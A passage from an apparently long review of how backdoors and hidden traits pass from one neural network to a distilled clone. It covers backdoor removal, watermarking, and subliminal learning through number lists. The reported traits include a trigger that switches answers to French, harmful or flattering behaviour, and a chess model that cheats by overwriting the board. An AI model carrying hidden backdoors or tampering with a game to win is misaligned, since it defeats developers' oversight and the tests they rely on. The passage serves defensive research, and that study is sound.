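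The same method did much worse in Xu and colleagues' table. It left the clean-label attack with a 95.9% success rate, whereas Li and colleagues reduced their version of that attack to 9.2%. The harder backdoors in Xu and colleagues' tests probably explain much of the difference. The method uses a fine-tuned copy as its guide, and that copy still has the hardest backdoors because fine-tuning barely affects them. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, also found that the method left too many attacks working. They improved on it by matching the relations between attention maps as well as the maps themselves.

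*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents MIMIC, a method for mitigating backdoors in encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features on which other people build classifiers. The clone starts from random weights and learns to match the encoder's final features and its attention maps at each layer.

Each layer's maps get a weight based on estimated mutual information, which is how much information the layer's activations contain about the final features. The theoretical case for these weights is weak because, in a network with no randomness, every layer fully determines the final features, so the true mutual information is the same for all layers. The estimates may instead reflect how easily the features can be read from each layer.

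MIMIC still worked well in practice. With 4% of the clean data, it reduced the average success rate of one attack from 97.7% to 8.1%, while MEDIC reduced it to 14.0% and neural attention distillation to 18.7%. Classifiers built on the cleaned encoders were 76.8% accurate with MIMIC and 65.8% with MEDIC. But MEDIC was designed for labelled classifiers, so the researchers had to adapt it for encoders.

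Random starting weights were not enough on their own to remove the backdoor. When Han and colleagues trained the clone without attention maps, the backdoor still worked 69% of the time. This clone learned the backdoor from the encoder's outputs on clean images.

### Triggers that occur in ordinary data

Ordinary distillation on clean images removes most image backdoors without any special weighting. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) planted four well-known backdoors in a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, each of which worked at least 97% of the time. In an 18-layer clone trained on clean photographs, none worked more than 0.8% of the time. The patch backdoor's success rate fell from 99.1% to 0.1%, the rate expected by chance with a thousand classes.

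They then planted a backdoor whose trigger is a visual pattern already common in ordinary photographs. The base network assigns the attacker's target class to clean images that have this pattern, so the clone's training includes examples of this rule. Two versions of this backdoor worked 96.2% and 96.7% of the time in the clone. Both also survived when the copier used photographs from another dataset or computer-generated images. They failed completely when the copier used images from only 50 ImageNet classes, excluding the target class.

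This kind of backdoor should be easier to notice than the others. The attacker relabelled 3–5% of the training images, so the network should assign about that share of clean images to a class that should get only 0.1%. The network was also 2 to 4 percentage points less accurate than a clean one. *INK* (2023) had already used natural image features in a similar way, and reports that its backdoor survived distillation while four earlier ones mostly failed.

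Other backdoors are inactive in the base network but work in the clone. *BackWeak* (2025) describes one called SCAR and suggests that it relies on patterns that fool many networks even if nobody has planted a backdoor. If an attacker trains the base network to ignore such a pattern, a clone may learn the task without learning to ignore the pattern. The clone can therefore have a working backdoor even if tests find none in the base network, so it is safer to test both.

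### Backdoors in language models

Language-model backdoors often use rare words as triggers, which makes them easy to lose in cloning. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took six Llama 2 models with backdoors that made them answer harmful requests, and trained clones to match their logits on a standard set of instructions. Only about 1% of the instructions contained trigger words. The triggers worked on between 10% and 93% of requests in the originals and on less than 6% in the clones.

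The researchers then made triggers from several words. As with the yellow polygon, the parts were common in ordinary data but almost never appeared together. These backdoors worked in clones up to about 60% of the time, and their success rate was higher when more of the training instructions contained at least one of the words.

Some of those clones had become less safe in general. A clone of one Qwen model gave harmful answers to 63.3% of requests with the trigger and 45.3% without it. A backdoor that made the same kind of model answer in French gives clearer evidence, because the clone answered in French 49.7% of the time with the trigger and 1.7% without it.

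Whether a backdoor survives cloning depends heavily on whether the clone has access to the original's probabilities. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) used base networks that refused ordinary requests when a trigger appeared. Clones trained on these networks' written answers refused 1.3% of triggered requests on average, no more than the 2.2% refused by the models they started from. Clones trained on the logits for the same instructions refused 31.0% on average and up to 85.5%. The sign classifier suggests this may be because parts of the trigger can shift the logits without changing the answer.

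In one clone, even a rare invented word triggered refusals 41.5% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with De Muri and colleagues' results for rare triggers. Refusals may transfer to a clone more easily than harmful answers because safety-trained models are already trained to refuse some requests. Most of Mansurov and colleagues' results also come from a single training run.

### When the trigger gets into the prompts

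A copier who collects prompts from the internet may pick up some that contain the trigger. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a clone of the same size. The trigger appeared in 2% of the prompts. The table shows how often the clone gave harmful answers.

| Distillation method | With trigger | Without trigger |
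|---|---|---|
| On the base network's written answers | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| On its probabilities for those answers | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| On-policy (on the clone's own answers) | 89.2% | 15.8% |

Removing harmful answers from the clone's text before each on-policy training step did not stop the backdoor from spreading. When a prompt contains the trigger, the base network gives more probability to the words of a harmful answer, and the clone learns from this even when it writes a harmless answer.

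To confirm this, the researchers gave the clone the same averaged probabilities for the triggered and clean versions of each prompt, and the difference in its behaviour almost disappeared. This experiment explains the transfer, but it can't be used against an unknown backdoor because it requires knowing the trigger.

The effect may be weaker in models that also process images. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) found that the base network's probabilities alone could not start the transfer when few prompts contained the trigger.

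A working trigger in a clone doesn't prove that the backdoor came from the base network. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) distilled models that refused whenever a two-letter string appeared, using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string. They also trained models on the same prompts without a base network, using refusals for the 150 triggered prompts and human-written answers for the rest. When the string came at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma models learned the backdoor almost as well from these examples alone. The smallest model, a half-billion-parameter Qwen, learned it only when distilled from a base network.

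The clone's backdoor can also respond to different inputs from the original's. Qwen base networks that had learned the trigger at the end of prompts refused 99.5% of triggered prompts and 99.0% of prompts ending in another two-letter string. Their clones refused 95.0% and 43.7%, respectively. Gemma base networks responded to the trigger anywhere in a prompt, while clones trained with it at the end responded to it only at the end. Sumit and colleagues recommend testing both models on the same inputs, including strings similar to the trigger and prompts with the trigger in different positions.

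### Backdoors that nobody can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical test if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. It also proves that an attacker can alter any network so that the gradient of every loss function is zero with respect to every weight, which means fine-tuning by gradient descent would leave the network unchanged.

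A trained clone avoids this obstacle because training changes the clone's weights, not the base network's. The clone could still acquire the backdoor from the data, and its owner might have no way to check. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) built an undetectable backdoor in a simple kind of model but did not test whether it survives further training.

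It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their starting point is a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find 17 + 25, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program three questions:

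- 17 + 60, which gives 77
- 25 − 60, which gives 65
- 77 + 65, which gives 42

At most 45% of such attempts include a wrong answer. If the user repeats the process with new random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly right. An attacker who has corrupted the answer to 17 + 25 gains little, because the user rarely asks that question directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods remove backdoors from a machine learning model if the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or certain simple yes-or-no rules. The guarantee holds however malicious the suspect model is, because it depends on the task and not on the model. They also show that no method can work without some assumption about the data. Nobody knows a suitable formula for recognising photographs or writing text, so for those tasks cloning on clean data is a practical defence but has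 no guarantee.

### Marks that owners want to keep

A backdoor can also serve as a watermark. The owner trains a network to give unusual answers to a secret set of inputs, and later checks whether a suspect network gives the same answers. If there are 50 secret inputs and an innocent network has a 10% chance of giving the unusual answer to each, it would give 20 or more of those answers only about once in 40 million tests.

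This calculation holds only if the 10% figure is correct. If innocent networks give the chosen answer to 30% of the secret inputs, the same result occurs about once in 12 tests. Han and colleagues report that in some cases clean classifiers gave the attacker's target label to 10–20% of triggered images. An owner therefore needs to try the secret inputs on many independently trained networks before accusing anyone.

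The opposite error, failing to recognise a copy, is common when the trigger is artificial. The distillation that reduced the patch backdoor to 0.1% would also erase a watermark made the same way. Lee and colleagues suggest using their natural patterns as watermarks instead. A copier can still remove these watermarks by leaving out the target class, and the owner has to accept a less accurate network.

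Entangled watermarks, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, are designed to survive cloning. The owner trains the network to represent the secret inputs with the same neurons as ordinary ones, which makes it hard for a clone to learn the task without also learning the mark. Jia and colleagues could identify stolen copies with 95% confidence using fewer than 100 queries, and the mark reduced the original network's accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

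Other methods need no planted mark. The conferrable adversarial examples in the previous section are a fingerprint, a property the network already has. Dataset inference, introduced by Pratyush Maini and colleagues in 2021, uses a different property: a network's training examples tend to lie further from its decision boundary than new examples do. A clone partly inherits this pattern. The owner measures these distances in the suspect network for some private training examples and some unseen examples, then tests whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, 50 training examples were enough to identify a stolen network with over 99% confidence.

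Sebastian Szyller and colleagues later found that dataset inference can lead to false accusations of copying. It sometimes flagged networks that were trained independently, on different examples from the same source the owner used.

### Watermarks in text

The owner of a language model can watermark the model's text. At each step, a secret key and the preceding words determine which tokens in the vocabulary are "green", and the model slightly favours those. Someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting green tokens, though readers won't notice it. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that a model trained on watermarked text acquires a faint preference for the same tokens.

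To test a suspect model, the owner gives it watermarked text and records its most likely next token at each position. If half of all tokens are green (favored by the watermark) and the test covers 1,000 positions, a model that was not trained on watermarked text should predict about 500 green tokens. It would predict 570 or more by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 tests. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports detection at this level when only 5% of the suspect's training text carried the watermark. Text without a watermark is hard to trace in realistic conditions.

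The false-positive rate is reliable only if an innocent model chooses green tokens half the time. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes two ways this can fail. First, a model may copy green phrases from the text it has just read. Second, the owner may have watermarked the text by choosing among finished passages instead of favouring individual tokens. The chosen passages then contain more green tokens in places where any similar model would have predicted them.

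In a long test, a small bias of this kind can make an innocent model look like a copy. If the model chose green tokens 53% of the time, it would score about 5,300 out of 10,000, and the calculated probability of scoring that high by chance would be about one in a billion.

### Comparing weights

An owner who can obtain a suspected copy's weights can test whether one network was derived from the other. Two networks trained from separate random weights should have their neurons in unrelated orders, while a fine-tuned copy usually keeps the original order. The tester measures how similar the networks are neuron by neuron, then randomly shuffles one network's neurons, for example 9,999 times, and repeats the measurement after each shuffle. If the networks are unrelated, the actual order has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring higher than every shuffle. The matching head numbers in GPT-2 and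 DistilGPT-2 are the same kind of evidence.

Sally Zhu and colleagues applied tests based on this idea to 21 public language models in 2025 and correctly identified every related pair among the 210 possible. A thief can defeat the simplest version by shuffling the neurons, so the researchers also developed a test that first matches the two models' neurons by their activations.

These tests detect shared starting weights, so they can identify a fine-tuned copy or a clone built from the original's layers. They would not be expected to flag a clone that started from its own random weights and was trained only on the original's answers.

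## Can a clone inherit traits that its training data never show?

A clone can acquire a trait of its base network from training data with no visible connection to that trait, an effect called subliminal learning. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described it in 2025, after finding that language models picked up a preference for owls from lists of numbers. They also reproduced the effect in a small digit classifier, where the cause is easier to see.

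### Learning digits from random noise

The classifier has a few more outputs than it needs. Ten are the logits for the ten digits, and the others have no meaning. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, used three extra outputs and ran the experiment 100 times:

1. They trained the base network to classify digits, using only its ten digit logits. The extra outputs changed too, because they depend on the same hidden layers.
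2. They gave the clone the weights that the base network had before training.
3. They trained the clone to match the base network's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise.

The clone's training included no digits, labels or digit logits. It still classified 55.3% of test digits correctly on average, where guessing would give about 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, reached 75.2% accuracy at reading digits with a network with one hidden layer. A clone with its own random starting weights scored 9.5%. Accuracy stayed at 8.4%, the same as with no training, when they trained only the weights leading to the extra outputs, but reached 73.1% when they trained only the hidden layer. The ability to read digits therefore reaches the clone through the hidden layer, which both sets of outputs use.

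In Stanton and colleagues' experiments, sharing starting weights with the original made no difference to a clone's ordinary fidelity, but those clones learned directly from the class outputs. A clone trained only on meaningless outputs needs the shared starting weights to link those outputs to digits.

### Why one training step helps

A network with two adjustable weights is enough to show the connection. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes a hidden value g = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its class output is 2g and its extra output is 3g. The 2 and the 3 stay fixed, and both networks start with w₁ = w₂ = 1.

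The base network takes one gradient step to raise its class output on the input (1, 0). That output rises by 2 per unit of w₁, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises w₁ by 0.2, to 1.2, and the class output from 2 to 2.4. The clone then takes one step at the same learning rate toward matching the base network's extra output on a different input.

| Clone's training input | Base network's extra output | Clone's extra output | Clone's new weights | Clone's class output at (1, 0) |
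|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 6.6 | 6 | 1.18 and 1.18 | 2.36 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.6 | 0 | 1.18 and 0.82 | 2.36 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 3 | 1 and 1 | 2 |

On the input (−1, 1), the clone has to lower its extra output, which falls when w₁ rises, so training raises w₁ again. On (0, 1), w₁ has no effect, and the clone learns nothing. Training on an input never lowers the clone's class output.

Li and colleagues derive the general rule. Let J_z be the table of slopes of the class logits with respect to the shared weights, measured on a digit image. Let J_h be the same table for the extra outputs, measured on a noise image. Let d be the change in the class logits that would lower the base network's loss fastest. With step sizes η_T for the base network and η for the clone:

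- the base network's step changes its weights by η_T J_zᵀd;
- this changes its extra outputs by η_T J_h J_zᵀd, which is the gap the clone has to close;
- the clone's step changes its weights by η J_hᵀ times that gap;
- the clone's class logits then change by J_z times the change in its weights.

Putting these together gives

Δz = η η_T · M Mᵀ d, where M = J_z J_hᵀ

The clone's progress in the direction d is d · Δz = η η_T ‖Mᵀd‖². This is a sum of squares, so it can be zero but never negative. For the input (1, 1) in the example, M is 6 and the progress is 0.01 × 36 = 0.36, which matches the rise from 2 to 2.36.

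The argument requires shared starting weights because M and Mᵀ must come from the same slopes. If the two networks started differently, the product would contain two unrelated matrices and could point in any direction. For example, if the clone's extra output were −3g instead of 3g, g would have to be negative to match 6.6 on the input (1, 1), and the clone's class output would fall as a result.

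### What the one-step argument leaves out

The formula is a first-order approximation, so it treats the slopes as constant, which is accurate only for small steps. It also covers only one training step per network, with one image per step. Real training takes thousands of steps, and the weights move far enough for the slopes to change.

For longer training, Li and colleagues split the clone's change into three parts. The first still contains a matrix times its own transpose, so it never opposes the base network's learning. The second comes from the change in slopes and the third from what the base network learned from other images, and both can have either sign. The researchers argue that these two average out over many steps while the first accumulates, but do not prove it.

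At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the clone's update with the update that would have improved its digit classification most. The two updates were less than 90° apart at 78% of steps, but the average cosine between them was only 0.0075, which corresponds to an angle of about 89.6°.

This slight tilt accounts for nearly all the transfer. When the researchers removed the part of each update that pointed towards better classification, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the clone still matched the extra outputs as well as before. They could remove it only because they knew what the hidden trait was and could measure its gradient.

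The formula may also explain why the number of extra outputs matters, since M Mᵀ can act in no more independent directions than there are extra outputs. In Li and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose sharply as they added outputs, levelled off somewhere between five and ten outputs, and reached about 83%. Noise worked better than real digits as training input. The researchers attribute this to noise varying in every direction, whereas real images leave some weights almost unused, as the input (0, 1) does in the example.

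### Preferences hidden in numbers

The best-known experiment by Cloud and colleagues uses a chat model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers give a model a system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation, that tells it to love cats and think about them all the time.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains something other than correctly formatted numbers.
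3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the fine-tuned copy about its favourite animal.

The instructed model is the base network here, and the fine-tuned copy is the clone. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the filter in the original experiments removed 23–38% of the answers. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The clone named cats as its favourite 91.1% of the time, up from 3.1% before training. After training on numbers from a model without the instruction, the rate was 2.9%, so number lists alone do not create the preference.

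Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found it for only a few animals, including cats and penguins. The effect also appeared when the base network wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning. It did not appear when the numbers came from GPT-4.1 and the clone was a Qwen model.

A clone can acquire traits similar to the base network's, sometimes more strongly than the original trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that transfer often spread to similar colours, whose probability sometimes rose more than the original's. Nief and colleagues saw the same with animals: clones of a network that preferred wolves often answered "wolverine".

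### Is a shared starting point necessary?

The theory and the failed transfer from GPT-4.1 to Qwen both suggested that the base network and the clone must start from the same weights for a trait to transfer. For language models, this usually means starting from the same pretrained model, which is a much stronger condition than sharing the random weights from before pretraining.

Tang and colleagues separated the two conditions using Pythia and OLMo, two families of openly published models whose versions differ in starting weights, the order of pretraining data, or the data themselves. They gave base networks a preference for an animal, had them generate lists of numbers, and trained thousands of clones on those lists with many different settings. Control clones learned from numbers generated by a model without the preference.

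The table shows how many clones gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. The last column gives the median gain among those clones, in percentage points.

| Base network and clone | Beat every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
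| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia to OLMo or the reverse | 14% | 2.5 |

By chance, these shares would each rarely exceed about 6%, so transfer does not strictly require shared starting weights. But the median gain of 0.8 points is much smaller than 35.3, and it covers only the clones that beat the controls. A few clones gained far more, up to 61.1 points. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the clones worse at predicting text.

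Traits can therefore transfer without shared initialisation, although shared initialisation predicts fairly well where transfer will be strong. Sharing the whole pretrained model matters most. In OLMo, traits transferred slightly better between models with the same pretraining text than between models with the same starting weights.

Shared weights mattered less when Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, which trains the clone on soft labels for text it generates. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the clone picked up more of the preference from a base network made from another model than from one made from its own pretrained model.

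Much of this transfer is easier to explain than learning from numbers, because the probabilities included words about bears even though the text never mentioned them. Words related to the animal appeared among the base network's ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as in the model before fine-tuning. Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss sharply reduced transfer, and almost eliminated it between a small and a larger Pythia model.

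Some models are also better at passing on traits than at acquiring them. The smallest Pythia model passed the preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. During pretraining, models became able to transmit a preference through soft labels between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, and to acquire one between 2,000 and 4,000. A failed transfer in one direction, or at one stage of pretraining, therefore does not show that two models are safe to combine.

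### Which numbers carry the preference?

One early explanation was token entanglement. A language model can't adjust all its logits independently, because they are computed from a much shorter list of activations. Amir Zur and colleagues found that raising the probability of "owl" also raised that of "087". They proposed that training a clone to produce "087" more often makes it favour owls. But when Simon Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled tokens from the training data, the preference still passed to the clone.

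Schrodi and colleagues instead attributed the transfer to divergence tokens, the few positions where base networks with different preferences would choose different next numbers. Excluding them from training removed most of the transfer. This shows where the signal is, but not why learning those numbers should change an answer about animals.

The signal may also lie in how often each number occurs. Tang and colleagues counted the first number in each of a base network's answers, then replaced every number in lists from an unbiased model with a random draw from those counts. The new lists matched the base network's frequencies, but their order was random. In Pythia models they still produced 40–92% of the original transfer, and in OLMo models 5–36%.

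Earlier tests had a different result. Shuffling numbers between answers greatly reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, even though it kept the numbers' frequencies the same. In those models, the order of the numbers or their match with the prompt seems to matter more than their frequencies.

### Does the clone learn a steering vector?

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of what the clone learns. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour in one direction. To find the vector for the instruction "love cats", they run the model on the same prompts with and without that instruction and average the differences in its activations.

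They tested this explanation at both ends of the process:

- When they removed the vector from the base network's activations while it wrote the numbers, the clone acquired almost none of the preference, although the instruction was still in place.
- When they added the vector without the instruction, the clone acquired the preference.
- After ordinary subliminal training, the clone's activations had shifted in nearly the same direction as the base network's. Undoing that shift removed more than half of the preference.

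The vector also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the preferences that transferred best in Qwen2.5-7B tended to be those that the vector could produce directly. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither adding the vector nor training on numbers affected the model's answers.

According to this account, adding a vector has meaningful effects, such as more talk of cats, and accidental ones, such as slightly different choices of numbers. Filtering removes the meaningful effects but leaves the accidental ones. A clone that starts from the same model can reproduce the accidental effects by learning the vector, which also gives it the meaningful ones. Another model represents cats differently, so training on the same numbers doesn't push it toward any particular trait. This fits the weak transfer between models that Tang and colleagues found with numbers, but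 doesn't explain why there was any.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, dispute part of this account. They made some base networks with steering vectors and others with system prompts. Clones of the steered networks learned the vector at the same layer where the researchers had added it. Clones of the prompted networks acquired the preference without showing a similar vector at any layer. Freezing the model and training only a vector on the number lists worked for lists from steered networks but failed for lists from prompted ones.

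The two studies used different models for most of their tests and computed their vectors differently. Hadley and Gultepe compared prompts about different animals, whereas Blank and colleagues compared prompts with and without the instruction, so a poor match with one study's vector doesn't rule out a match with the other's. The failed attempt to train any single vector is stronger evidence, although it covered only one layer in each model.

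Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to the weights of the starting model before making both the base network and the clone from it. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If the numbers in the training data reflected real associations with animals, noise should have weakened the signal. Both accounts hold that accidental features of the weights carry the signal, and this result supports that idea.

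### The dispute over LoRA and optimisers

Most of these experiments fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes a model's weight matrices and trains a small addition to each. The addition is the product of two narrow matrices, and their width is called the rank. For a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix, LoRA at rank 8 trains 57,344 numbers instead of about 12.8 million.

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of this method. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was strongest at a middling rank (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One clone, trained on numbers under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, chose wolves 97.9% of the time under that prompt and 0.9% under one that called it Qwen. Tests for hidden traits should therefore use both the clone's training prompt and the one planned for deployment.

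Blank and colleagues likewise found no transfer in three models when they trained all the weights, and none with plain stochastic gradient descent. A few weights have very large gradients, and plain gradient descent moves these most. The optimiser Adam adjusts the step for each weight. If two weights have typical gradients of 100 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the first a thousand times as far, while Adam moves them by similar amounts. According to Blank and colleagues, Adam's adjustment lets a weak but consistent signal survive.

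However, transfer does not require LoRA or Adam. Tang and colleagues transferred a preference in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model by training all the weights with plain gradient descent, though this needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. Tang and colleagues report that Nief and colleagues also achieved transfer with plain gradient descent at a suitable learning rate. Blank and colleagues tried to reproduce a result of this kind but could not.

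So the word "artefact" is too strong. But the small Pythia model is much smaller than the 7-billion-parameter chat model in which two groups found that training all the weights removed the effect. Results conflict even under LoRA. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 clones chose the target animal almost every time.

When a trait fails to transfer, the failure may be due more to the training method than to the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that two Llama 3 models acquired almost nothing from the usual procedure. Adding 16 random tokens to the system prompt, in both training and testing, produced clear transfer. So did training only the embedding matrix, which holds the list of numbers that represents each token. Hu, Koyejo and Potts suggest that both changes make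 it easier for the clone to learn something that acts like a new system prompt.

### New skills, a backdoor and cheating

A one-line instruction can produce a simple trait such as a favourite animal. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested harder traits in *Beyond Owls*. In every test, the clone and its base network started from the same model.

| Trait | Comparison | Base network | Clone | What the clone learned from |
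|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a random network (R²) | 0.27 for a linear formula | 0.92 | 0.38 | Probabilities, 250,000 word lists and 10,000 general answers |
| Counting letters | 27.3% before training | 95.2% | 59.8% | Text of 11,000 general answers |
| French after a female name | 0.0% after a male name | 95.5% | 23.5% | Probabilities, 90,000 number lists |
| Cheating at chess | 10.9% before training | Nearly every game | 58.3% | Probabilities, 100,000 number lists |

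The first task was to predict the four outputs of a small neural network with random weights, given its four inputs. No model could have seen this function before, and the base network needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The clone's R², the share of the variation in the outputs that its predictions explain, was 0.38. This was far below the base network's 0.92 but above the best linear formula's score, so the clone had learned some of the function's nonlinear structure. Two other random networks gave similar but weaker results.

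This transfer needed soft labels. The researchers trained the clone on the base network's 32 most likely tokens at each position, after removing digits and words related to the task. A clone trained on the text alone scored an R² of zero, although it had learned to answer with four whole numbers, which the model did only 0.1% of the time before training.

Letter counting was easier to pass on, perhaps because the model could already do it a little. Training the clone on the text of ordinary answers was enough to transfer the skill. Restricting LoRA to the attention layers in both networks raised the clone's accuracy from 44.1% to 59.8%.

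The third trait is a backdoor that makes the network answer in French after a female name. The training data contained neither names nor French. Ordinary distillation on clean inputs often loses a backdoor, as the previous section described, but these clones started from the same model as the base network. They answered in French after a female name between 15.0% and 38.8% of the time, depending on the run. To strengthen the signal, the researchers kept only the half of the number lists that were most typical of the base network. Without soft labels, transfer took 4.5 million lists, and the clone answered a female name in French at most 17.0% of the time.

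In the chess test, a model plays against a chess program that it can beat only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. The researchers used a steering vector to make the base network cheat. Clones trained on numbers from this steered model cheated in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%. Clones trained on numbers from unsteered or randomly steered models cheated in at most 7.3%, so training on number lists doesn't by itself make a model cheat. Each clone played only 64 games, but all three clones of the cheating model cheated in at least half of theirs.

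The steering-vector explanation is also limited, because a single vector at one layer can't reproduce everything the clone learned. For the random network, Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector directly on the task, and it did as well as the clone, with an R² of 0.39. But when they added 0.5 to every input, the vector's score fell to 0.11, while the clone's fell only to 0.29.

### From numbers to pictures

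When a model processes both text and images, a trait it learns from numbers can affect both. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one such model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on number lists. The lists came from base networks instructed to love a particular animal, colour, pattern, art style or object. In 53 of 56 clones, the activations for unrelated pictures moved towards those for pictures of the favoured thing. For animals and colours, the average movement was 5.4% of the distance between the activations for pictures of the favoured thing and those for pictures of others in its category.

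The researchers then used the clones in an image generator to convert written prompts into activations. With prompts such as "A predator", the favoured animal appeared 4 to 9 percentage points more often. Favoured colours, patterns and styles appeared barely more often. A change in a clone's activations therefore doesn't always produce a visible change in the images.

The clones mostly acquired the topic, but acquired the attitude much less reliably. Clones of a model instructed to hate cats named cats as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for clones of a model instructed to love them and 8% for the original model. Clones did acquire the attitude towards the colour crimson, naming it as their favourite 65% of the time when the base network loved it and 3% when it hated it.

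### Harmful behaviour

Cloud and colleagues also transferred misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful conduct that the developer did not intend, through data with no visible sign of it. The chess experiment is a narrow example of the same effect. Dubiński and colleagues point out that subtler forms of misalignment, such as secret loyalty to a person or government, are hard to produce and measure, so nobody knows whether they transfer this way.

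A biased model can influence another without writing any of its training text. Hu and colleagues used a method called logit-linear selection, which Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues had introduced. It starts from existing pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better. The selecting model scores each pair by how much a hidden instruction increases its preference for the better answer:

score = (gap with the instruction) − (gap without it)

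The gap is the log-probability of the better answer minus that of the worse one. A pair's score is the gap with the instruction minus the gap without it, so gaps of 3 and 1 give a score of 2. The researchers kept 25,000 high-scoring pairs out of 740,000. One selection used an instruction to be evil, and another used an instruction to flatter the user. Training on the selected pairs increased the intended trait in the model used for selection and in models from other families.

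This result is more worrying for developers who rely on using different models, because it does not depend on the quirks of one set of weights. It is also less like cloning, since the selected answers may contain faint signs of flattery or malice that any model can learn.

Scores alone can transmit a trait too. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model only on its own answers, after a second model had scored each one. The trained model picked up the second model's hidden trait, but this stopped when the researchers removed the differences between the second model's scores and another judge's.

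### What filtering can and cannot do

Filtering can stop a trait from passing through text that mentions it, but can't reliably stop it from passing through numbers that each look harmless, because the signal may lie in which numbers occur or in what order. Shuffling the data weakens transfer in some models, but in some of Tang and colleagues' tests, how often each number occurs was enough to preserve most of it.

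When a clone learns from soft labels, the developer also needs to filter the probabilities. In Tang and colleagues' work, removing the animal names from the loss reduced transfer much more than removing them from the text, though some transfer remained when the two networks came from the same model. A developer can filter this way only for traits they already suspect.

When a clone trains on sampled text, starting it from a different pretrained model is a stronger precaution. In Dubiński and colleagues' letter-counting test, a model from the Nemotron family scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen base network's answers, and 9.3% after training on answers from a Qwen model without the skill. But soft labels and selected preference pairs can carry traits between model families.

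Changing the training method has had mixed results. Liminal training penalises a clone for moving away from its starting model early in training. Its inventors reported that it reduced transfer in small language models. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, it lowered the clone's accuracy only from 55.3% to 49.0%. The clone learned more slowly at first, then sped up as the penalty faded.

Developers can also look for the trait before training on the data. Hadley and Gultepe checked whether the gradients from a set of number lists pointed towards a particular animal. The check worked for steered base networks, though less clearly in Llama than in Gemma, and it failed for prompted ones.

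Hu and colleagues had more success with a method called SALVE, which searches for a system prompt that would explain the data. It has three steps:

1. Train a list of 128 artificial tokens that, placed where the system prompt goes, make the data as probable as possible. The model's weights stay fixed.
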